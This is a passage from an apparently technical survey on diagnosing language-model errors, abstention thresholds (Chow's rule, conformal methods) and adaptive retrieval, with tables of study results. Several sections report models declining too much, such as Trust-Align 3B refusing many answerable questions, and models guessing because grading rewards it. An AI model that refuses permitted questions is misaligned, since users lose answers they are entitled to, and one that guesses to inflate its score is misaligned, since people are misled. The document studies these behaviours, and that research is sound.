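However, a recoverable error can still be hard to recover. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly in only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama in 13%. A system that reworded such a question many times and took a majority vote would usually still get it wrong. The researchers could identify the right answer because they had the answer key.

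The labels also depend on how many attempts the researchers gave the model. Each new paraphrase can relabel a persistent error as recoverable, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, but they treat the number of persistent errors as an upper limit. Two studies could therefore label the same error differently. If a model has a 15% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 38% chance of being wrong six times in a row. Simhi and colleagues' test would then record the fact as missing, although a different wording might have produced the answer.

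Language models can make errors even when the answer is in the prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models a line such as "KEY1 = [apple]", followed by filler text, a second key with a different value and more filler. They then asked for the value of the first key. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B failed all 400 trials, but it succeeded in 399 when the researchers repeated the correct line at intervals before the question. At a shorter distance, a probe could read the right value from the model's activations in 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, compared with 2% by guessing. Retrieving the same document again would be unlikely to fix such errors, but moving the relevant passage closer to the question might. However, the researchers knew which line to repeat, and a working system would have to identify it.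 The tasks were also artificial and the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so larger models may rarely fail in this way.

### Can a probe identify the kind?

Simhi and colleagues' 2024 study also tested whether a model's activations can be used to identify the kind of error. They trained a simple classifier to sort answers into three groups of equal size, which were right answers, wrong answers where the model had the fact, and wrong answers where it lacked the fact. The classifier was right about 50% of the time with the milder prompts and 60–70% of the time with the harshest one, compared with 33% for guessing. It used activations from the end of the answer, so it could help choose a repair but could not prevent the first wrong answer.

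Orgad and colleagues used a finer set of categories. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by how often the right answer appeared, how often the most common wrong answer appeared, and how many different answers there were. The categories covered 96% of the errors made by Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each category, they trained a probe to distinguish it from the others. Each probe took the activations from a single answer as input. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

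| Pattern among 30 answers | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

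The probes did best on the patterns that are easiest to detect without them. A refusal is visible in the text, and semantic entropy already detects questions that produce many different answers. The probes did worst when the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A warning would be most useful to a router in that case, because sampling doesn't reveal the error.

The categories predict where using a probe to choose among the 30 answers works. Orgad and colleagues found that it sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the right answer appeared only occasionally or competed evenly with a wrong one. On questions the model usually got right, there was little to gain. An average over all questions would hide this difference, which may be one reason Xi and colleagues found that choosing by probe score was hardly better than a majority vote.

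The best signal also varies with the kind of error. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that checked the model's wording for doubt were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors. Among the methods based on uncertainty, those that used internal activations detected persistent errors best. In principle, a router could use this pattern to diagnose the kind of error. If a probe gives a high risk score but the samples all agree, the error is more likely to be persistent, and drawing more samples is unlikely to help.

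A developer would have to collect new labels for each model, because different models often get different questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues looked at facts that two models had both learned. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, only 10–36% were answered wrongly by both.

### Can a model name the cause itself?

A model that can name the cause of its own difficulty needs no probe, and developers can use it without access to its activations. Liu and colleagues built ConfuseBench, the benchmark described earlier, to test this ability. They define the three causes by the uncertainty that remains after supplying some of the missing pieces. In these definitions, H is the entropy of the answer, and an ideal model is one that can solve the query perfectly if it has all the information:

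- limited ability = H(answer, given the query, documents and clarification) for the model itself
- missing documents = H(answer, given the query and clarification) for an ideal model
- ambiguity = H(answer, given the query and documents) for an ideal model

Nobody can calculate the last two, because no ideal model exists. The researchers approximated all three by adding and removing information. They used five existing datasets covering general questions, requests to an assistant, and tasks that require software tools.

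To find cases of limited ability, the researchers gave a model each query with the documents that contained the answer, and kept the queries it still got wrong. When the model answered correctly, they replaced some of those documents, chosen at random, with others. The queries it then got wrong became cases of missing documents.

For ambiguity, they took naturally ambiguous questions from one dataset. For the other four, they converted each query into a diagram of its meaning, had GPT-4o remove or alter details, and turned the result back into a vaguer query. They kept the vaguer query if the model failed on it but succeeded when given a clarification. From each dataset, they selected 50 cases of missing documents, 50 of ambiguity and 30 of limited ability, for a total of 650.

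A model that always diagnosed missing documents, or always diagnosed ambiguity, would score about 38% on this mix. The best model scored 55%, but Llama 3 70B scored only 41%.

GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous queries, but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those beyond the model's ability. (This breakdown is approximate, because it implies an overall score of about 41%, while the paper gives 49% elsewhere.) When GPT-4o labeled a query ambiguous, it was right 41% of the time, which adds almost nothing to knowing that 38% of all the queries were ambiguous. Its reports of missing documents were more informative, and 53% of them were correct.

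Irrelevant documents explain some of the false reports of ambiguity. If a user clearly asks for the best yoga class in New York and the model is given a document about classes in London, it may ask whether the user meant London when it should search again.

To improve the diagnosis, Liu and colleagues had the model write a follow-up question first and judged the cause from that question. If the follow-up repeats the original query or makes no sense, they conclude the model has not understood the query and needs to reason longer. If it asks for an objective fact, the system should retrieve documents. If it has several reasonable answers, the system should ask the user.

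When two such judgments disagree, the method gives the model an invented answer to the follow-up question and asks for a different one. If the question is "Which city are you referring to?" and the invented answer is "New York", the model can easily answer "London". But if the question asks for yoga classes in New York, the model has no other facts to draw on and tends to repeat the invented answer. A different plausible answer therefore suggests that only the user can settle the question.

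The table shows how often each approach identified the right cause.

| Model | Direct choice | Judged from the follow-up question | With the invented-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 54% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 48% | 50% |

A small model can learn to write the follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding questions that led to a correct answer, and used GPT-4o for the classification. Training raised the pair's accuracy from 54% to 61%, the same as when GPT-4o also wrote the questions.

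Even in the best result, about four in ten predictions are wrong. In the policy example at the start, the router had to identify the cause about 68% of the time to do better than declining to answer. That example used invented penalties and only two causes, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a router with this accuracy would be useful only if wrong choices did little harm.

The scores also depend on how the researchers built the cases. Each case has a single label, but a real query can be vague, lack a document and be hard to reason about at the same time. GPT-4o created four-fifths of the ambiguous cases by removing details, and people may be vague in other ways. The limited-ability label depends on the model, since a case that one model fails may be easy for another. The mix of cases also matters, because a model that always gives ambiguity as the cause would score well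 in a service where most failures come from vague requests. A developer should therefore test a current model on failures from the actual service before relying on these figures.

### Why do ambiguous questions mislead error predictors?

When a question has several right answers, as in the earlier example of "anagram" and "dyslexia", disagreement among samples is a poor sign of error. That disagreement mixes reducible uncertainty, which a better model could remove, with irreducible uncertainty, which no model could remove without more information from the user.

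Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding an estimate of ambiguity. They trained a small network to estimate the probability, a, that a question is ambiguous. They also trained two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combined their scores:

error score = (1 − a) × score from the clear-question predictor + a × score from the ambiguous-question predictor

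The score measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its most doubtful answers. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 means discarding every wrong answer first. With Qwen3-14B, adding the estimate of ambiguity to semantic entropy raised the score from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA, and from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions. When the predictor already combined all six measures of uncertainty, the score rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA. A developer who already uses several signals therefore has little to gain from adding the estimate.

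It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. The network that estimated ambiguity was only moderately accurate (AUROC of about 0.72 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Yet its estimates often helped more than the dataset's own labels, which raised the score for semantic entropy on TriviaQA only to 0.67. The researchers suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The network may also have detected something else, such as how hard a question is. The TriviaQA labels came from a language model and may contain errors. The researchers chose their settings on the same TriviaQA and AmbigQA questions they used to report results, so the reported gains on those datasets may be somewhat inflated.

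One example shows how the correction works. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two acceptable answers: 256, the total, and 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave Qwen3-14B's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adding the estimate of ambiguity lowered that chance to almost zero, and the answer was acceptable. But the network only narrowly distinguished this question from a clear one about the number of lines in a sonnet, giving the first a 53% chance of being ambiguous and the second 44%.

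The tests count any valid answer as correct, which a working system often can't do. An employee who asks how much leave they get wants the figure for their own contract, and the correct figure for other staff would mislead them. If the estimate of ambiguity only lowers the predicted risk, the router may return an answer when it should ask a question. Keeping the two scores separate would be safer, because a high chance of ambiguity could then prompt a clarifying question even when the answer is valid on one reading.

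## When does declining to answer help?

To abstain sensibly, a system needs to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but it doesn't need to diagnose why, which has proved difficult. It can therefore use whichever signals best predict failure. However, abstaining doesn't correct the mistakes, and it withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

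p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above 0, which gives Chow's rule:

answer only if p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, k is 1 and the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% when k is 3, and 90% when k is 9. When there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0 and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

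The rule also covers the earlier example, in which a wrong answer carried a loss of 100, an abstention 20 and a right answer 0. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 20 and a wrong one loses 80, so k is 4 and the threshold is 80%. The threshold depends on what happens after a refusal. If the employee can find the answer in the handbook within a minute, abstaining might carry a loss of only 5, and the threshold rises to 95%. If nobody else can help and abstaining carries a loss of 50, the threshold falls to 50%.

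Chow's rule assumes that p is an accurate probability, so it needs a well-calibrated predictor. It also compares only answering and abstaining, whereas many systems could look something up or ask the user instead. In a cascade, the system abstains only after the strongest model has failed to reach the threshold.

### What abstaining gives up

A risk-coverage curve shows how many answers a system must withhold to reach a given error rate. The developer ranks a set of graded answers by confidence, withholds the least confident first, and plots the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of questions answered.

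Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It then withholds its 200 least confident answers, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are correct. It now gives 80 wrong answers out of 800, so its error rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, but it has also withheld 80 correct answers. The table continues the example with invented figures. Its last column gives the value of k above which withholding another 200 answers is worthwhile.

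| Answers withheld | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Right answers lost | Error rate | Worthwhile if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 0 | 20% | – |
| 200 | 80% | 80 | 80 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 400 | 60% | 40 | 240 | 6.7% | 4 |
| 600 | 40% | 20 | 420 | 5% | 9 |

The first 200 abstentions remove 120 errors and lose 80 right answers, so they help if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. The next 200 remove 40 errors and lose 160 right answers. The last 200 lower the error rate by less than two percentage points and lose nine right answers for every error they remove.

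The shape of the curve depends on the confidence score. If the system withheld 200 answers at random, it would drop about 40 wrong ones and 160 right ones, and its error rate would stay at 20%. With a perfect score, it would withhold all 200 wrong answers, and its error rate would fall to 0 at the same coverage.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer can read a threshold off the curve, but the error rate on new questions may be higher than on the questions used to draw it. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that limits this risk. One version works as follows:

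1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, say 1,000, leaving out any used to build the confidence score.
2. Have the system answer them all, mark the answers, and record the confidence of each.
3. Choose the highest acceptable chance that the next question will get a wrong answer, say 5%.
4. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that pass it, add 1, and divide by 1,001.
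5. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 5%.

In this case the system can let through up to 49 wrong answers. Even if it also gets the next question wrong, there will be at most 50 wrong answers among 1,001 questions, which is just under 5%. If the next question comes from the same source as the rest, it is no more likely than any other to be one of the 50.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the table above, a threshold that lets through 49 wrong answers falls between the second and third rows. If the errors are spread evenly between those rows, the system answers about 645 questions and its selective risk is 7.6%.

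Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, described earlier, limits selective risk directly. For each threshold it tries, it calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors in the sample. Among the thresholds where that rate meets the target, it keeps the one with the most coverage. The calculated rate depends heavily on the sample size. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, the developer can be 95% sure that the true rate is below about 12% with 800 answers, but only that it is below about 17% with 80.

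Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues developed a conformal method for language models, which guarantees a limit on the share of questions answered wrongly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists it among earlier methods that rely on agreement among a model's own answers. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, however poor, because a system can always meet it by declining more questions. If the model gives its highest confidence to wrong answers on more than 5% of questions, the system can meet a 5% target only by declining everything.

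The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the marked ones and that the marking is correct. It applies only on average, so a system can meet it and still do much worse for one group of users or one kind of question.

### Do models decline by themselves?

Many systems set no threshold and leave it to the model to say that it cannot answer. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test how often models do so when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, including questions with no known answer, questions with false premises, questions about events after the model's training or matters of opinion, and questions with missing or unclear information. One example of missing information is a dog's weight, left out of a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. For three datasets, the researchers deleted everything before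 the final question from maths and science problems.

A reply counted as an abstention if the model admitted uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. The main score was how often the model abstained on questions that called for it. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

The 20 models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on one set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In two reasoning models, training for reasoning had cut abstention by 24% on average compared with the models they came from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the same training had made answers more accurate. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

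Two pairs of models are a small sample, but a different comparison gives a similar result. Tülu 3 is an open model with published copies from each stage of its training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through the first two stages and then worsened after the last, which rewards answers that a program can check. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless refusals.

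These models are now old, and later researchers have tried to reverse the effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that reasoning models often detect that a question has no answer but answer it anyway. They gave five open models unsolvable maths problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" to such problems. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing details or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly at one of these points.

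The remedy uses a probe to monitor the model's reasoning for signs that the question is unanswerable, then steers the model towards abstaining. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell from 62.0% to 60.9%. With Qwen3-14B, abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2%. None of the five models lost more than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on solvable problems from the same dataset.

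Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, changed the training instead. They observed that models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so they penalised whatever came after it:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − m) / n

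Here n is the number of sentences of reasoning and m is the position of the first sentence to mention that something is missing. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences scores 0.63. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it scores 0.92.

Across three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, abstention rose by about 15 to 18 percentage points (the abstract and the results section give different averages). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain reward for correct responses, including correct abstentions, also raised abstention, and it lowered accuracy by 2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on questions where abstaining is the right response. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so it is unclear how well abstention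 carries over to other kinds of questions.

Both remedies depend on the question visibly lacking information needed to answer it. A model that has learned to detect a missing number may still give the wrong date for a battle, because a question about the date isn't missing any information.

### When a model declines too much

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when the facts they need are missing, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The models had access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in those pages and 300 concerned features documented later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the old pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer.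 Qwen3 32B answered 0 because it wrongly concluded that the item did not exist, and Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8. Only Gemma's reply counted as a correct abstention, because an item missing from the old pages may still exist.

The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some with reasoning both on and off. Without documents, the configurations correctly declined to answer 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average. With five passages from the wiki, the average was 56.4%. When models could request up to two more rounds of searching, the average fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Related material sometimes led to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

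Newer and larger models were no better at abstaining. Without documents, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none, which supports the AbstentionBench result with evidence from more recent models. With documents, reasoning made no consistent difference.

Some developers have trained models specifically to abstain. Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy across all the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as the original. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it was trained to answer only from the documents, whereas this test also allowed answers from memory.

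Chow's scoring shows when such a model is worth having. The last two rows of the table apply it to the published rates for all 1,000 questions, counting an unsupported claim that an item doesn't exist as a wrong answer. The scores are approximate because the accuracy figures give half credit for partly correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Trust-Align 3B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 35.7% | 89.3% | 83.3% |
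| Answerable questions attempted | about 98% | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 69.5% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −190 | −20 | 250 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 | −4,450 | −1,450 | −1,600 |

The model with extra training scores higher than the original if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the reward for a right one. Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training to abstain, scores higher than both unless the penalty reaches about six times the reward. At that point, a system that declined every question would score 0 and beat all three. None of these models adjusts how often it declines to match the penalty. A threshold on a good confidence score is meant to make that adjustment possible.

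Instructions can produce much of the same caution as training. Abstain-R1 3B, another model trained to abstain, had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% with its own prompt. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-3B, which had not been trained to abstain, reached 75.7%, more than double its usual rate, and attempted 75.9% of answerable questions.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute models' tendency to guess rather than abstain to the way developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In Chow's terms, k is 0, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The model that guesses scores 64,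 and the one that declines scores 60. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score 28, and the other would still score 60.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details. They argue that adding separate tests for false answers will not be enough, because developers will continue to optimise for the main ones. They want the main tests to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule solved for k, so a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). The instructions need to state the threshold because the penalty determines whether a guess is worthwhile.

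Guessing raises the expected score on such tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. Whether test scores shape models' behavior is an empirical question. The same paper notes that developers also train models on one of these benchmarks, the maths set GSM8K, where any reply without the right number gets no reward. The drop in abstention after Tülu 3's last stage of training fits this account. An experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fits it too. In that experiment, a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers. This caused no severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

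One objection is that benchmarks are only part of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on human ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change that preference.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a model cannot detect when its statements lack support, so rewarding abstention cannot teach it when to abstain. Evidence from probes suggests that this claim is too strong, since training could use the information in a model's activations. But the objection has some merit for confident errors.

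Stating the penalty may also have little effect on a model that cannot act on it. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes putting the payoffs in a deployed system's prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. But in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, small models given the payoffs often declined to answer questions for which they had separately reported at least 90% confidence.

At least one prominent ranking now includes a test that penalises wrong answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' explanation of how it compares AI models, lists AA-Omniscience among the tests in the company's main index. The test asks difficult factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Abstaining scores zero, so k is 1.

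When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). The company has revised the test since its launch, so scores from the two years are not strictly comparable. In November 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second for the share of right answers (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

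The penalty changes which model comes first. In the results that include Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon came first because it made fewer mistakes. It was not among the top three for right answers, so it got at most 66% right and at most about 12% wrong. A higher penalty would widen the gap. If a wrong answer lost more than about three times the points a right one earned, Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored higher by declining every question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the penalty would have to be at least 5.5 times as large as the reward.

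Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In an earlier set of results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

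## When does looking something up or asking the user help?

Unlike abstaining, looking something up or asking the user can turn a wrong answer into a right one, because it can supply information the model lacks. This works only if the information exists, the system can get it, and the model uses it.

### How adaptive retrieval works

Adaptive retrieval searches for documents only when a signal suggests they will help. The system decides whether to search, writes a query, and checks whether the results are enough to answer the question.

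The rule that starts a search is called the trigger, and it can use most of the signals described earlier. *DRAGIN* (2024) measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options for each next token, and searches when the spread for any token in a reasoning step passes a threshold. *SeaKR* samples several continuations of the step and searches when the model's activations vary too much between them. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses both methods as baselines, along with a probe that starts a search whenever it marks a step as factually wrong. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) describes two triggers that need training. Self-RAG trains the model itself to write a special token when it needs documents, and other tokens that assess the passages it receives. Adaptive-RAG trains a separate classifier to judge how complex the question is, then chooses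 no search, one search or several.

The simplest search query is the user's own question, but it can retrieve passages that resemble the question without answering it. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) gives an example in which such passages led to a wrong answer. If an employee asks whether the company will pay for a desk chair, the question might match a page on how to adjust a chair, while a search for "home office expenses" would find the right policy. *DRAGIN* builds its query from the tokens that mattered most to the uncertain step, as measured by the model's attention weights.

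After a search, the system has to decide whether to answer, search again or give up. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) tests a rule that allows up to three searches. The system answers once its confidence reaches 0.7 and otherwise searches again. If its confidence is still below 0.7 after the third search, it abstains if the confidence is 0.3 or lower and escalates the case if it is higher.

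Sometimes retrieval is worthwhile only with this check. In the example at the start, retrieving the expenses policy cost 2 units and left a 6% chance of a wrong answer, compared with 40% without the policy. Suppose the search finds the policy only half the time. The chance of error is then 23% and the total cost is 25, which is more than the cost of declining to answer, 20. If the system recognises when the policy is missing and declines in those cases, the total falls to 15.

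Documents can also make a model less certain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studied a small model that graded answers to factual questions. Retrieval lowered the model's uncertainty on most items but raised it on 14–29%, especially where the passages were only partly relevant or the sources conflicted. The system abstains when uncertainty stays too high after retrieval. Letting the model decide when to stop is riskier. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop using a source they have judged useless, so a developer may do better to enforce a stopping rule outside the model.

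The drop in abstention after extra searching also appeared outside the Minecraft test. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally raised accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention on unanswerable ones. Unnecessary searching was more common in reasoning models and when the search results were poor.

### Does it beat retrieving every time?

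Two comparisons mostly favoured adaptive retrieval over constant retrieval. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that simple uncertainty triggers gave better answers than constant retrieval, with fewer than one search and at most two model calls per question. More elaborate methods did slightly better on some datasets but needed more model calls. The comparison used the best uncertainty measure for each dataset, which a developer would not know in advance. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), the best trigger reached an F1 score (word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.605, while constant retrieval scored 0.552 with twice as many searches. In another comparison from the same paper, constant retrieval did better but used almost twice as many searches.

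Dong and colleagues show why the results vary. Documents turn some wrong answers into right ones, and some right answers into wrong ones. Let r be the share of all questions that retrieval rescues and h the share that it spoils. Retrieving every time changes accuracy by r − h. A perfect router would retrieve only for the questions that retrieval rescues, so it would gain r over never retrieving and h over always retrieving:

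largest possible gain over the better fixed policy = the smaller of r and h

If retrieval almost never spoils an answer, a router can add almost nothing to always retrieving.

The test used two Qwen3 models and two sources of documents. One source was a small pool of passages supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, and the other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The router used the model's average log-probability for a draft answer written without documents. The comparison policy either gave every question the same number of passages or chose the number at random. The router and the comparison policy could each use up to two passages per question on average. The last two columns give the router's gain in percentage points, first under that limit and then against a simple policy that takes no longer to run.

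| Questions and model | Source | Accuracy with no passages | Accuracy with five | Rescued (r) | Spoiled (h) | Router's gain | Gain at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Supplied pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
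| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 0.6 | −2.7 |

The router helped most where retrieval corrected many answers and spoiled about as many. But a large possible gain does not guarantee a real one, as the last row shows. The router also has to draft an answer to every question, which takes nearly as long as answering with one passage. After accounting for that time, the gain remained only where the router skipped retrieval for most questions.

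Confidence was also a better guide to whether to retrieve than to how much. Its AUROC was 0.63–0.74 for predicting whether a first passage would help or harm an answer, but 0.44–0.58, close to chance, for the step from one passage to five. When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, the router beat the best simple policy in all seven settings tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. That advantage would matter to a developer who pays per passage, but in most settings it disappeared once the time for the draft was counted.

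*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six datasets. Each model gave a draft answer and a confidence score, and the system retrieved five passages if the score fell below a threshold fitted to that model.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
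| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The router used 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but 28% more tokens, because of the drafts. Its advantage in F1 is weak evidence for adaptive retrieval. The router differed significantly from constant retrieval in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, scoring higher in two and lower in one. In one of the two where it scored higher, GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.8% of questions. Skipping retrieval for the other 1.2% could have added at most 0.012 to F1, but the gain was 0.034, so most of it must have come from something else, such as a difference in prompts or chance variation between runs.

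A model's stated confidence predicted only weakly whether retrieval would improve its answer (AUROC 0.63). More accurate confidence may help somewhat. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and used that confidence to decide when to retrieve. On five datasets, this outperformed both always retrieving and two older triggers that searched far more often.

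### Why evidence may fail to correct an answer

A search can return relevant passages and still miss the one that matters. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, examined 200 questions on which ordinary retrieval did worse than graph retrieval, which follows recorded links between people, places and things. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answering usually means combining facts from two documents. In about 60% of the 200, ordinary retrieval found passages about both things in the question but not the passage connecting them. In about 20%, it found the wrong thing with the same name, and in the other 20%, the passages lacked a specific fact, such as a year.

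The model's rating of its evidence tends to miss the most common of these gaps. Suppose someone asks for the birth date of the director of the studio where a singer recorded her first album. The search returns biographies of several studio directors and a list of the singer's albums, but nothing about which studio she used. Every passage looks relevant, and Lathkar reports that models rate such evidence at 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1. Across four datasets, these ratings predicted where graph retrieval would do better with an AUROC of 0.495, about the same as guessing. A more useful check would be to list each fact the answer depends on and look for a passage that supports it.

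Lathkar also argues, on thin evidence, that supplying one fact from a chain of three makes a model more confident in wrong answers. The effect was small with one measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and reversed with another. On 200 new questions, the model's underlying tendency to be more confident when ordinary retrieval had failed was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study's comparison of search methods is more useful to a developer. Using graph retrieval for every question gave an F1 of 0.472, while a router that sent 72% of questions to graph retrieval gave 0.426.

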